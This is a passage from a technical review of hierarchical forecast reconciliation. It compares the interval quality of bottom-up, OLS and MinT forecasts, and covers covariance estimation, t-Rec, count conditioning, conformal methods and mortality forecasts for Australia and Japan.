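By default, `csmvn()` uses the same type of covariance matrix for the spread of the base forecasts as for the weights. For OLS weights that is the identity matrix, which gives every series an error variance of 1, whatever its actual errors. In the three-series example, the 80% interval for the total would be 95.6 to 97.7 instead of 90.6 to 102.7. The user can keep the OLS weights but choose an estimated covariance matrix for the spread with the argument `comb_base`.

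FoReco leaves out score optimisation because Girolimetto and colleagues judge that least-squares methods usually perform better and need less computation. Panagiotelis and colleagues provide score optimisation in their package, ProbReco.

Girolimetto and colleagues refer users to bayesRecon for conditioning, which also has a Python version. An extension connects bayesRecon to fable, a widely used family of forecasting packages. The extension offers MinT when the base forecasts are normal and conditioning methods when the bottom-level forecasts are counts. *fable.intermittent* (2026) demonstrates the extension on daily sales of 118 pasta products from four brands.

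## Whether minimum-trace weights guarantee better intervals than bottom-up

In the three-series example, MinT's interval for the total was less than half as wide as the bottom-up interval and had the same coverage. More generally, MinT's expected interval score is at least as good as bottom-up's for every series in any hierarchy if both methods start from the same base forecasts, the base forecast errors are jointly normal with mean zero, and the forecaster knows their covariance matrix W. The guarantee can fail if any of these conditions is not met.

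### Wickramasuriya's results on the log score

Wickramasuriya starts with a joint normal base forecast with covariance W and proves that, among all weights that satisfy GS = I, the MinT weights give the reconciled forecast the best expected joint log score. Bottom-up and OLS weights also satisfy GS = I, so MinT's expected score is at least as good as theirs.

The proof shows that the expected score depends on G only through the determinant of GWG′, the error covariance matrix of the reconciled bottom-level forecasts.

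1. For n bottom-level series with reconciled errors d, the log score is (n/2) log 2π + ½ log det(GWG′) + ½ d′(GWG′)⁻¹d. Scoring the whole hierarchy only adds a constant.
2. Because GS = I, the reconciled errors are G times the base errors, so their covariance matrix is GWG′. This is the same matrix that appears in the last term, so the expected value of that term is n/2 for every G.
3. Only ½ log det(GWG′) still depends on G.
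4. Every allowed G consists of the bottom-up weights plus some multiple of the gaps between the upper-level forecasts and the summed bottom-level forecasts. Setting the derivative with respect to these multiples to zero gives one solution, the MinT weights, and the second derivatives confirm that it is a minimum.

At the solution, the reconciled bottom-level errors are uncorrelated with the gaps, so a linear adjustment based on the gaps can't improve the forecasts further.

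The square root of the determinant is proportional to the size of the joint prediction region for the bottom level. With two regions, this region is an ellipse. In the three-series example, where the base errors are uncorrelated with variances of 25, 36 and 64, the results are:

| Method | det(GWG′) | Area of the ellipse relative to bottom-up | Expected log score for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | 2,304 | 100% | 6.71 |
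| OLS | 534 | 48% | 5.98 |
| MinT | 461 | 45% | 5.90 |

A small determinant of the error covariance matrix doesn't guarantee a narrow interval for every series. If two independent errors have variances of 1 and 100, the determinant is 100. If both variances are 11, the determinant is larger, at 121, but each interval is only about a third as wide as the wider interval in the first case.

Wickramasuriya therefore also compared MinT and OLS series by series. For a correct normal forecast of one series, the expected log score is a constant plus the logarithm of the error standard deviation. Wickramasuriya's earlier work on point forecasts had shown that MinT's error variance is no larger than that of OLS for any series, so its expected log score is no worse. Wickramasuriya also notes that, for a given W, normal OLS intervals are at least as wide as MinT intervals.

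### From the log score to the interval score

As shown earlier, no weights with GS = I give any series a smaller error variance than MinT does with the true W. Bottom-up weights satisfy GS = I, so this result covers them.

For correct normal intervals, the expected interval score is proportional to the error standard deviation, so it ranks the methods in the same order. These are the expected scores of the 80% intervals in the example:

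| Method | Total | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base forecasts | 17.5 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| Bottom-up | 35.1 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| OLS | 16.5 | 17.9 | 20.8 |
| MinT | 15.7 | 17.8 | 19.6 |

The order would be the same for 95% intervals or under the continuous ranked probability score, because the expected score in both cases is also proportional to the standard deviation. MinT is at least as good for every series, so its average score is also at least as good however a forecaster weights the levels.

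*Conformal Prediction for Hierarchical Data* proves a similar result without assuming normal errors. Its intervals come from split conformal prediction, in which the forecaster fits the models on one part of the data, computes their errors on another, and adds low and high quantiles of those errors to the new forecast. If the errors are independent across dates and have an elliptical distribution with a known covariance matrix, MinT gives the smallest expected squared interval length for every series among all weights with GS = I.

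MinT shortens the intervals without reducing coverage. If the errors are independent across dates and have no ties, coverage is between the nominal level and slightly above it, whatever weights the forecaster chooses. For example, when the errors are computed from 99 dates, 80% intervals cover between 80% and 82% of outcomes. However, time series errors are often related from one date to the next, and the theorem does not apply in that case.

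All these guarantees hold on average, so bottom-up can still score better in a particular period. If the total in the example turns out to be 85, the bottom-up interval of 77.2 to 102.8 contains it and scores 25.6. The MinT interval of 92.3 to 103.7 misses it by 7.3 and scores 84. Bottom-up has the better score whenever the total is below about 90.9, and the probability of such a total is 5.5% under the MinT forecast.

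### OLS has no such guarantee

OLS gives fixed weights to the base forecasts, however inaccurate they are. Suppose the error variance of the direct forecast of the total is 400 instead of 25. The reconciled error variances are then:

| Series | Bottom-up | OLS | MinT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 189 | 80 |
| A | 36 | 68 | 33 |
| B | 64 | 77 | 56 |

OLS is worse than bottom-up for all three series. For the total, the expected score of its 80% interval is 48.2, compared with 35.1 for bottom-up and 31.4 for MinT. OLS lowers the sum of the error variances from 500 for the unadjusted forecasts to 333, but bottom-up lowers it to 200 by discarding the poor forecast of the total. MinT gives that forecast a weight of 20% for the total, because its errors are independent of the others and it still contains some information.

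OLS becomes worse than bottom-up at a different point for each series. In this example, it does so when the error variance of the direct forecast exceeds 116 for A, 200 for the total and 284 for B. With a variance of 150, OLS would improve the intervals for the total and B but worsen the one for A.

With 77 regions directly below the country, OLS barely changes the direct national forecast, so the OLS national interval is almost the same as the base interval. Whether it beats bottom-up depends almost entirely on whether the direct forecast is more accurate than the sum of the regional forecasts. The direct forecast can be much worse if adding up the regions hides a pattern, as in the earlier example where sales doubled each year in one region and halved in the other.

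### When bottom-up is already optimal

MinT's adjustments to the bottom-level forecasts depend on the coefficients from Nguyen and colleagues' regression of past errors on past gaps. If these coefficients are all zero, MinT leaves the bottom-level forecasts unchanged, so its forecasts and intervals match those of bottom-up. Bottom-up is therefore optimal among all weights with GS = I exactly when the bottom-level errors are uncorrelated with the gaps.

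The same regression shows how much MinT can narrow the bottom-up intervals. When there is only one gap, MinT multiplies the standard deviation of each bottom-up forecast error by √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between that error and the gap. A correlation of 0.3 narrows the interval by only 5%, and a correlation of 0.5 narrows it by 13%. For the total in the main example, r is 0.89, which reduces the standard deviation from 10 to 4.47. With several gaps, r² is the share of the error's variance that a regression on all the gaps explains.

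The error variances alone don't show whether the condition holds. Suppose an analyst at head office adds up the regional forecasts and then makes adjustments that have nothing to do with what will happen. If these adjustments have a variance of 45, the direct forecast of the total has an error variance of 36 + 64 + 45 = 145. Another analyst might forecast the total from separate evidence, with the same error variance of 145 but errors independent of the regional ones. The error variances for the reconciled total are:

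| Direct forecast of the total | Bottom-up | OLS | MinT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional sum plus unrelated adjustments | 100 | 120 | 100 |
| Separate evidence | 100 | 76 | 59 |

The first analyst's direct forecast adds only noise, so MinT gives it no weight and OLS makes the interval worse. The second analyst's forecast is no more accurate, but it contains new information, so both combinations improve on bottom-up.

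When the bottom-level errors are uncorrelated with the gaps, the error variance of a direct forecast equals that of the summed forecast plus the variance of the gap. So if a direct forecast is more accurate than the sum, bottom-up is not optimal. A less accurate direct forecast doesn't show that bottom-up is optimal, since the second analyst's forecast is less accurate than the sum but still useful.

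Neubauer and Filzmoser (2024), in *Rediscovering Bottom-Up*, prove that bottom-up is optimal for a simple temporal hierarchy of quarterly and yearly series. Each quarterly value is a fixed fraction of the previous one plus a new random shock, and each yearly value is the sum of its quarters. They derive W for one-year-ahead forecasts and show that the MinT weights equal the bottom-up weights.

This is because the quarterly model already uses all the information in the yearly history. Its errors come only from future shocks and the gap depends only on past data, so the errors and the gap are uncorrelated. Neubauer and Filzmoser also simulated 100 such hierarchies and estimated W from the errors. The estimated weights averaged close to zero for the yearly forecast and close to one for each of that year's quarterly forecasts.

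They report similar findings for more complex models and for some that were misspecified. But they also cite 2017 experiments by Athanasopoulos and co-authors in which bottom-up became less accurate when the models were misspecified. When a model is wrong, the gap between the national forecast and the regional sum can help predict its errors. In the earlier example of 16 regional models that omit a summer rise, the national forecast exceeds the regional sum every summer, when the regional forecasts are too low.

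For geographical hierarchies, the same argument holds only if the regional models are correct and no region's past helps to predict another region. Nguyen and colleagues consider this very unlikely in real data. MinT with the true W should therefore have some advantage over bottom-up in most real hierarchies, though perhaps a small one.

### Biased base forecasts

Bias moves an interval away from the outcomes without necessarily changing its width. The table shows the coverage and expected score of 80% intervals for the total in the main example. The forecaster knows the variances of the base errors around their means but does not know about any bias.

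| Bias | Bottom-up coverage | Bottom-up score | MinT coverage | MinT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 35.1 | 80% | 15.7 |
| Each regional forecast too high by 5 | 60% | 53.4 | 76% | 17.3 |
| Direct forecast of the total too high by 10 | 80% | 35.1 | 30% | 42.9 |

MinT's advantage grows if the regional forecasts are biased, because it gives their sum a weight of only 20%. But if the direct forecast of the total is biased, MinT's forecast keeps 80% of that bias, its interval is too narrow to allow for it, and bottom-up scores better.

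The log-score theorem can still hold when base forecasts are biased, if W includes the bias. Wickramasuriya defines W as the expected products of the base errors, so a variance of 25 and a bias of 10 give an entry of 25 + 10² = 125. The proof requires no other assumption about the mean of the errors. With this W, MinT gives the biased forecast less weight and produces a wider interval. In the last row, its coverage rises to 79% and its expected score improves to 25.8, which is better than bottom-up's.

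That improvement is not guaranteed for interval scores in general, because they depend on bias and spread separately, and W contains only their combined effect. If the forecaster can estimate the bias, it is better to remove it before combining the forecasts, which brings the score back to 15.7. The conformal intervals remove a constant bias automatically. If past forecasts were usually 10 too high, the quantiles of the past errors are centred near −10 and move the new interval down.

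### Errors that are not normal

MinT minimises the error variance for any distribution with finite variances. But Nugteren, Abolghasemi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hierarchical Bayes meets hierarchical forecasting* that it has been proved optimal under the log score only for jointly normal base forecasts.

The guarantee for interval scores also holds for elliptical distributions with finite variances, such as the Student's t with more than two degrees of freedom. All linear combinations of jointly elliptical errors have the same shape and differ only in centre and scale, so the expected score of a correct interval is still proportional to the standard deviation, though the constant differs from that for the normal distribution.

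With other distributions, a forecast can have a smaller error variance but a worse interval. Suppose a wholesaler's regional orders are mostly fixed by contract. The sum of the regional forecasts is exactly right in 96% of periods, 20 too high in 2% and 20 too low in 2%, so its error variance is 16. The direct forecast of the total has an independent normal error with the same variance. MinT averages the two forecasts, which halves the error variance to 8.

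The 10% and 90% quantiles of the bottom-up distribution both equal its point forecast, so its 80% interval has zero width. It still contains 96% of outcomes and has an expected score of 8.0. The MinT interval is 5.5 wide and has an expected score of 9.9, even when the forecaster uses the correct quantiles of the combined distribution. MinT reduces the rare large errors, which dominate the variance, but adds a small error in almost every period.

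Sparse sales data have a similar shape, with many zeros and occasional large orders, although real forecasts are seldom exactly right. For such data, the variance is a poor guide to the quality of an interval.

### Different base forecasts and an unknown W

The theorem compares bottom-up with MinT only when both use the same regional forecasts, so it doesn't rule out a bottom-up forecaster beating MinT with better regional models. Bertani and colleagues' joint model of Australian tourism, which used different regional forecasts from MinT, had better energy scores. Even with the same base forecasts, weights that don't satisfy GS = I can do better than MinT. In the simulation where each base forecast used only its own series' past, Nguyen and colleagues reduced the sum of mean squared errors from 8.57 with ideal MinT weights to 8.48 with ideal unconstrained weights.

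The guarantee also requires the true W for both the weights and the widths, but forecasters have only an estimate. Nugteren and colleagues warn that MinT can make forecasts worse at some levels while improving accuracy overall. In the simulations in *Conformal Prediction for Hierarchical Data*, MinT with an estimated W gave much shorter intervals than the unadjusted forecasts in small hierarchies. It had no clear advantage in the two largest of the six hierarchies, where its intervals were about 2% longer than the unadjusted ones in one and about 1% shorter in the other.

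## When combined intervals come out too narrow

When forecasters estimate the error covariance W from past errors, mistakes in the estimate tend to make MinT intervals too narrow. For Hu and Kang's 85 tourism series, W contains 85 variances and 3,570 covariances, but 20 years of quarterly data provide at most 80 errors per series from which to estimate them.

### Sample, diagonal and shrinkage estimates

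The sample estimate of the covariance between two series is the product of their residuals on each date, averaged over all dates. With 40 dates, an estimated correlation has a standard error of about 0.16 when the true correlation is zero. If there are fewer dates than series, the sample covariance matrix has no inverse and the usual MinT formula doesn't work.

The diagonal estimate, which gives the WLS weights, keeps only the 85 variances and is much less noisy.

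The usual compromise is a shrinkage estimate, which Carrara, Azzimonti and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling uncertainty in the covariance matrix for probabilistic forecast reconciliation*, write as

W = (1 − λ)W<sub>sample</sub> + λW<sub>diagonal</sub>,

with λ between 0 and 1. A λ of 0.25 leaves the variances unchanged and reduces a correlation of 0.6 to 0.45. The standard formula for λ gives a larger value when the sample correlations are less reliable. Any λ above zero also gives the matrix an inverse, as long as every series has some error variance.

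Shrinkage can make the intervals for totals too narrow. In the earlier three-series example with base error variances of 101, 37 and 65, most of the total's error comes from chance variation in A and B. Suppose the forecaster knows the true W but shrinks it before calculating the weights and the widths:

| λ | Calculated standard deviation of the total | Real coverage of the 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
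| 0 | 10.0 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 9.4 | 77% |
| 0.5 | 8.7 | 73% |
| 1 | 7.1 | 64% |

The true standard deviation is about 10.0 in every row. Shrinking the covariances makes the three forecasts look more independent than they are, so the calculation assumes more of their errors will cancel. The width formula SGWG′S′ doesn't need an inverse, so a forecaster could use the shrunk matrix for the weights and the sample matrix for the widths.

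### Weights fitted to past errors

The sample matrix also gives intervals that are too narrow. MinT's adjustments are then the coefficients from a regression of past errors on past gaps, and a regression fits the data used to estimate it better than it fits new data.

The tourism hierarchy has nine upper-level series, so there are nine gaps. With p gaps, T past dates and independent normal errors, the calculated variance of each reconciled forecast is on average (T − p)/T times the variance that the true W would give. The real variance is (T − 1)/(T − p − 1) times that ideal variance. With nine gaps, the results are:

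| Past dates | Calculated variance relative to ideal | Real variance relative to ideal | Real coverage of the 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.78 | 1.30 | 67% |
| 100 | 0.91 | 1.10 | 75% |
| 500 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 79% |

Shrinkage reduces this overfitting because the weights respond less to chance patterns in the errors. Bottom-up and OLS avoid it because their weights don't depend on past errors. Chatfield's warning about overly narrow intervals still applies to all the methods.

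### Longer horizons

For longer horizons, the usual shortcut of multiplying the one-step covariance matrix by a single number k changes the widths but not the weights. Often no single number fits every series. In simple exponential smoothing, if the model moves its level by a fraction a of each new error, the error variance h steps ahead is 1 + (h − 1)a² times the one-step variance. In the first section, a was 0.8 for region AA, 0.2 for region AB and 0.5 for state A, so their variances four steps ahead are 2.92, 1.12 and 1.75 times the one-step values. Setting k to 1 would reduce the coverage of AA's 80% base interval to 55%, and setting k to 4 would make AB's interval almost twice as wide as it should be.

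The weights would also be wrong, because AA's forecast becomes less reliable relative to AB's as the horizon grows. Carrara and colleagues note that there is no standard estimate for longer horizons. They cite a 2024 study that used multi-step residuals instead, which avoids assuming a single multiple. But a short series has few multi-step residuals that don't overlap.

### Disagreement does not widen normal intervals

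Zambon, Agosto and colleagues (2023), in *Properties of the reconciled distributions for Gaussian and count forecasts*, prove that MinT never increases the stated variance of any series when the base forecasts are normal. The reconciled covariance matrix of the bottom level is the original one minus

KQ⁻¹K′,

where K holds the covariances between the bottom-level errors and the gaps, and Q is the covariance matrix of the gaps. The diagonal entries of the subtracted matrix cannot be negative, and a similar formula holds for the upper levels. The forecasts themselves don't appear in either formula, so the size of the disagreement between levels has no effect on the widths.

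In the main three-series example, the error variances are 25 for the total, 36 for A and 64 for B. Suppose the direct forecast of the total is 130 instead of 100, while the parts still sum to 90. The gap is now 40, or 3.6 of its standard deviations. If the assumed variances were right and the forecasts unbiased, a gap at least this large would occur about once in 3,000 periods. These are the 80% intervals:

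| Series | Base forecast | MinT |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 123.6 to 136.4 | 116.3 to 127.7 |
| A | 32.3 to 47.7 | 45.0 to 58.0 |
| B | 39.7 to 60.3 | 63.3 to 77.6 |

Every MinT interval has the same width as when the gap was 10. The new interval for B is 30% narrower than the old one, even though the two don't overlap. Most forecasters would conclude from such a gap that at least one model had failed, and would want wider intervals. MinT intervals don't widen because the method treats W as known, so a large gap can only count as an unlucky draw from the assumed errors. OLS and bottom-up intervals have fixed widths for the same reason.

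The theorem concerns the variance that the method computes, so it holds even if the base forecasts are biased or W is wrong. In those cases the actual errors can be much larger than the computed variance implies.

### Carrying the uncertainty about W into the intervals

Carrara and colleagues replace the single estimate of W with a probability distribution over possible matrices. Their method, t-Rec, works as follows.

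1. Compute the errors of a simple forecast for each series, which repeats either the last value or the value from the same season a year earlier. Use the shrunk covariance matrix of these errors as the centre of a prior distribution for W. The prior is an inverse-Wishart distribution, a standard choice for covariance matrices.
2. Choose how much weight to give the prior by testing how well it helps to predict each past residual from the others.
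3. Update the prior with the residuals of the actual base models, treating them as independent across dates and jointly normal.
4. Average the normal forecast over all the plausible matrices. The result is a multivariate t distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal.
5. Condition this distribution on the sums. The result is another multivariate t distribution with a known formula, so simulation isn't needed.

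With a single gap d, the variance of the reconciled distribution is proportional to 1 + d²/Q, where Q now grows with the amount of evidence about W (the number of past dates plus the weight of the prior). A large gap therefore widens the intervals, but less so when the record of errors is long. The next table applies the method to the three-series example, with the distribution of W centred on the true matrix.

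| Evidence about W | Half-width of the total's 80% interval, gap of 10 | Half-width, gap of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5.5 | 8.4 |
| 20 | 5.6 | 7.3 |
| 104 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| MinT, W treated as known | 5.7 | 5.7 |

Carrara and colleagues first tested t-Rec on 10,000 simulated hierarchies, each with a total and two parts, using deliberately misspecified base models. With 12 observations, MinT's intervals for the total were on average 10% narrower than the base intervals, and its 95% interval score, averaged over the three series, was 7% worse than the base forecasts' score. At the 95% level, t-Rec's intervals for the total were 2% wider than the base intervals, and its average score was 5% better than the base forecasts' score. The two methods had similar point errors. With 55 observations, MinT scored 1% better than the base forecasts and t-Rec scored 4% better.

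They then made one-step-ahead forecasts of Australian tourism, with 105 monthly series and 84 quarterly ones. The table shows average coverage:

| Data | Observations for fitting | 80% intervals, MinT | 80% intervals, t-Rec | 95% intervals, MinT | 95% intervals, t-Rec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 55 | 74% | 77% | 88% | 91% |
| Monthly | 110 | 79% | 81% | 91% | 93% |
| Quarterly | 25 | 69% | 75% | 86% | 91% |
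| Quarterly | 40 | 69% | 77% | 87% | 92% |

The 95% intervals for monthly overnight stays in Switzerland and its 26 cantons covered 83% of outcomes with MinT and 88% with t-Rec. t-Rec improved coverage in all three data sets, but most of its intervals were still too narrow.

The base intervals for the quarterly data were probably already too narrow, and combination probably wasn't the main cause of the low coverage. MinT's intervals were only about 5% narrower than the base intervals. If the base intervals had covered 80% of outcomes and the errors had stayed the same size, narrowing the intervals by 5% would have reduced coverage to about 78%, not 69%.

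Carrara and colleagues also tested a version that replaced the distribution of W with its most probable matrix. This version had the worst interval scores, which they attribute to ignoring the uncertainty in W. But the most probable matrix of an inverse-Wishart distribution has smaller variances than the average matrix. With 27 series, as in the Swiss data, and evidence worth 100 observations, its variances are only 56% as large. The comparison therefore exaggerates how much the intervals gain from allowing for uncertainty.

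### Choosing weights for the worst case

Aikawa, Yoshitake and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Time Series Forecasting with Robust Reconciliation*, look for weights that work reasonably well for a range of matrices. They resample the past dates 5,000 times, estimate the inverse of W each time, and take a central range of values for each entry. They then choose the weights that minimize the largest weighted sum of squared past errors that any inverse matrix within these ranges can produce.

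The method was tested on four data sets, using base forecasts from Prophet, an open-source forecasting tool. The table shows root mean squared errors relative to those of the base forecasts, so values below 1 are improvements. Bottom-up summation doesn't change the bottom-level forecasts, so their value is exactly 1.

| Data | Total, bottom-up | Total, MinT | Total, robust | Bottom level, MinT | Bottom level, robust |
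|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian births | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Australian tourism | 2.13 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Walmart sales | 1.13 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Swiss electricity | 1.02 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 1.02 | 1.01 |

The robust weights gave the best forecast of the total in all four data sets but were much worse than MinT for the 27 tourism zones. Aikawa and colleagues suggest that the estimated W was already accurate for tourism, which made the robust weights too cautious. They can't check this directly because the true W is unknown.

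The gains may not all come from robustness. The optimisation doesn't require GS = I, so it can also correct biased base forecasts, which MinT can't do. A version without the worst-case step would separate the two effects, but the comparison doesn't include one. Each data set has only one test period, as short as 19 days for electricity. The births hierarchy lists "AUS" among its nine states, which suggests it includes the national series as one of its own parts.

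Aikawa and colleagues evaluated only point forecasts. Their method provides weights but no new way to calculate interval widths, so calculating them would still require an estimate of W.

### Counts can become more uncertain

Conditioning on the sums can widen the intervals when the forecasts are for counts. Zambon and colleagues give an example with two series that can each be only 0 or 1. The forecast probability of a 1 is 30% for A and 20% for B. A separate forecast gives the total a 10% chance of being 0, 20% of being 1 and 70% of being 2. If the three forecasts are independent, the probability of each coherent outcome is proportional to the product of its probabilities:

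| A | B | Total | Probability from A and B | Probability from the total's forecast | Product | After conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.1 | 0.056 | 32% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.2 | 0.048 | 28% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.2 | 0.028 | 16% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.06 | 0.7 | 0.042 | 24% |

The products sum to 0.174, the probability that independent draws for A and B would sum to an independent draw for the total. Dividing each product by this sum gives the last column. The probability of a 1 rises to 52% for A and 40% for B. The variances rise from 0.21 to 0.25 for A, from 0.16 to 0.24 for B and from 0.44 to 0.56 for the total. A series that is always 0 or 1 is most uncertain when the probability of a 1 is 50%, so evidence that moves the probability towards 50% makes the forecast less certain.

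Zambon and colleagues' next example uses Poisson distributions, which are common for counts and have a variance equal to their mean. The means are 0.5 for A, 0.8 for B and 6 for the total, so the forecasts disagree strongly, and independent draws for A and B would add up to the draw for the total only 3% of the time. The 80% intervals in the last two columns follow from these distributions.

| Series | Mean before | Mean after | Variance before | Variance after | 80% interval before | 80% interval after |
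|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| B | 0.8 | 1.56 | 0.8 | 1.13 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 3 |
| Total | 6.0 | 2.53 | 6.0 | 1.41 | 3 to 9 | 1 to 4 |

The intervals for the parts widen because their means rise and variance increases with the mean. The total's interval becomes much narrower despite the disagreement between the forecasts.

### Why all the means can move towards zero

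With normal forecasts and errors that are independent between levels, the reconciled total always lies between the direct forecast and the sum of the parts. With counts, it can be lower than both. When the Poisson means are 0.5 for A, 0.8 for B and 1.5 for the direct forecast of their total, the parts sum to 1.3, but Zambon and colleagues find a reconciled mean of 1.11 for the total. The means of A and B also fall, to 0.43 and 0.68.

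The mean falls because the distributions have a long upper tail. The chance of a total of 4 or more is 4.3% under the sum of the parts and 6.6% under the direct forecast. Conditioning multiplies the two small probabilities for each of these outcomes, which reduces the chance to 0.7%. The lower tail stops at zero, so there is no matching loss on that side. With larger means of 5 and 7 for the parts and 18 for the total, the distributions are more symmetric, and the reconciled total of 14.4 lies between 12 and 18 as usual.

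The shift is justified only if the forecasts are independent evidence. Suppose the direct forecast of the total is a copy of the distribution that A and B imply, with a mean of 1.3. It adds no information, but conditioning on it as if it were independent still lowers the mean to 1.01 and narrows the distribution.

Zambon and colleagues applied conditioning to daily counts of extreme movements in the price of insurance against company default, for 29 European companies in five sectors over 3,508 trading days. On 96% of days, the reconciled mean of the total was below both the direct forecast and the sum of the sector forecasts. The average width of the total's 90% interval fell from 6.9 to 3.3, and its coverage fell from 96% to 91%. Narrowing helped here because the base intervals were too wide. However, Zambon and colleagues fitted and evaluated the models on the same days, so coverage on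 new data could be lower.

### Other methods for counts and proportions

It would be simpler to reconcile counts with ordinary weights and round the results, but the rounded parts may not add up to the rounded total. *Discrete forecast reconciliation* (Zhang, Panagiotelis and Kang, 2023) gives the example of two parts forecast at 0.4 each and a total of 0.8, which round to 0, 0 and 1.

Their own method moves probability from incoherent outcomes to nearby coherent ones. For example, the outcome "A = 0, B = 1, total = 0" is one unit away from both "all zero" and "A = 0, B = 1, total = 1". The method learns how to divide the probability between these two by minimising the Brier score on past forecasts. The Brier score is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and 1 if the outcome happened or 0 if it did not.

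In 1,000 simulations with two correlated 0-or-1 series, the joint Brier score, multiplied by 100, was 88.7 for the base forecasts, 71.2 for bottom-up and 69.6 for the new method. The new method improved the forecast of the total but made those of the parts slightly worse. The bottom-up forecasts were calculated as if the two series were independent, so a bottom-up method with the right dependence might have scored closer to the new method.

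The number of possible outcomes grows very quickly with the number of series, so Zhang and colleagues also developed a stepwise version. They tested it on seven daily series and a weekly total, where its joint score was 97.74, compared with 97.77 for bottom-up.

*Coherent Hierarchical Forecasting for Proportion and Discrete Time Series* (Comiskey, 2026) starts from a bottom-up sum of independent distributions. It then reweights the distribution of each total so that its mean matches the direct forecast, and leaves the bottom-level forecasts unchanged.

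For Poisson forecasts, this reweighting restores the direct forecast. If the parts have means of 0.5 and 0.8 and the direct forecast has a mean of 6, the reweighted distribution of the total is Poisson with mean 6. The means of the parts still sum to 1.3, so the forecasts are not coherent as Panagiotelis and colleagues define the term.

Comiskey's results show the danger of assuming independence. On 26 weeks of syphilis cases in US states, the plain bottom-up sum had an energy score more than three times that of a conditioning method. After reweighting, the two methods' scores were almost equal.

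For proportions, such as the share of infants who die, forecasters sometimes apply MinT to the logit, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), then transform back. This keeps every forecast between 0 and 1, but Comiskey shows that transforming back introduces bias. Averages on the logit scale also don't match averages of proportions. Two equally large groups with proportions of 10% and 50% have an overall proportion of 30%, but averaging their logits and transforming back gives 25%.

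This may be why MinT on the logit scale systematically underestimated national infant mortality in Comiskey's Australian application. The reweighted bottom-up sum had a 72% lower continuous ranked probability score than MinT for the national series, but its joint energy score was seven times as high as MinT's, mainly because of the unadjusted bottom-level forecasts.

### Conformal prediction for hierarchies

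Split conformal prediction sets interval widths from the observed errors of the reconciled forecasts, so the widths don't depend on W being estimated correctly. When W is unknown, the method in *Conformal Prediction for Hierarchical Data* splits the past data into three parts instead of two and uses the middle part only to estimate W and calculate the weights.

The third part supplies the errors for the intervals and isn't used to fit the models or the weights. A poor estimate of W can therefore make the intervals wider but can't reduce their coverage below the nominal level, as long as the errors are independent across dates and have the same distribution on every date.

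OLS also has a guarantee on width that doesn't require W. If the errors are elliptical as well, the sum of the expected squared widths over all series is no larger with OLS than without reconciliation, though individual intervals can still become wider.

The method needs a lot of data. A 95% interval requires at least 39 dates in the third part, because with fewer the formula gives an infinitely wide interval. Splitting 80 quarters into three equal parts leaves only 26 or 27 in each. An 80% interval needs nine, but with nine, its endpoints are the largest and smallest past errors.

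The guarantee also applies only to average coverage. The interval for each series has the same width in every period, even when the forecasts from different levels disagree strongly.

Real time series often break the assumption that errors keep the same distribution. *Probabilistic Forecasting of Electric Vehicle Charging in a Time-varying Hierarchical Infrastructure* (Principato, Amara-Ouali and colleagues, 2026) studies daily demand at 1,398 public charging stations in Scotland, with totals for 32 local authorities and the country. Demand in Glasgow dropped in April 2023 when new tariffs came in, so earlier errors were a poor guide to later ones.

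One remedy is adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021. It widens the next interval after a miss and narrows it slightly after a hit. For an 80% interval, each miss might lower the target miss rate by 0.8 percentage points and each hit raise it by 0.2. These changes balance when one outcome in five is a miss, so long-run coverage moves towards 80% even if the errors change.

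The hierarchy also changes as stations open and close. Principato and colleagues adjust the summing matrix each day so that the totals include only active stations, and they aim for 90% coverage that accounts for which stations are active. They report valid intervals at every level, but they define a station as active if its demand that day was above zero, and assume the forecaster knows this in advance. That is reasonable for planned closures, but an operator can't know beforehand that an open rural station will have no customers.

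## Mortality forecasts in Australia and Japan

The first interval comparisons on real data used death records from Australia and Japan. These comparisons predate most of the theory in the last few sections, and flaws in how the intervals were built affect the rankings. Death records also suit bottom-up summation unusually well, because mortality in both countries fell for decades and many of the small series show the decline clearly.

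### Infant deaths in Australia

Shang and Smith fitted exponential smoothing models to the 27 series of Australian infant deaths for 1933 to 1993 and forecast up to ten years ahead. They then added one year of data at a time until 2003. This gave ten forecasts one year ahead, nine forecasts two years ahead, and so on down to one forecast ten years ahead. The table shows the mean absolute percentage errors over all horizons.

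| Level | Number of series | Base | Bottom-up | OLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 1 | 7.0 | 6.9 | 3.7 |
| Sex | 2 | 12.1 | 7.2 | 6.5 |
| State | 8 | 23.9 | 24.6 | 22.8 |
| Sex and state | 16 | 31.4 | 31.4 | 31.4 |
| Average of the four levels | | 18.6 | 17.5 | 16.1 |

Most of the advantage of OLS over the base forecasts comes from the top two levels, which contain only three of the 27 series. If every series is weighted equally, the average errors are 26.9 for base, 26.7 for bottom-up and 26.0 for OLS. Shang and Smith found a statistically significant difference between OLS and bottom-up only for the national series. Their tests treated the ten horizons as separate experiments, although forecasts at different horizons were scored against many of the same outcomes.

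Shang and Smith built intervals only for bottom-up, so their study cannot rank the methods' intervals. They simulated each bottom-level series from its own fitted model, which preserves the dependence between years but not between series. The nominal level was 80%, and coverage pools all 27 series:

| Years ahead | Coverage | Joint test statistic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 5.73 |
| 2 | 72% | 4.55 |
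| 3 | 75% | 1.87 |
| 4 | 69% | 3.24 |
| 5 | 64% | 9.23 |
| 6 | 73% | 5.28 |
| 7 | 72% | 5.94 |
| 8 | 69% | 4.03 |
| 9 | 72% | 2.55 |
| 10 | 74% | 5.01 |

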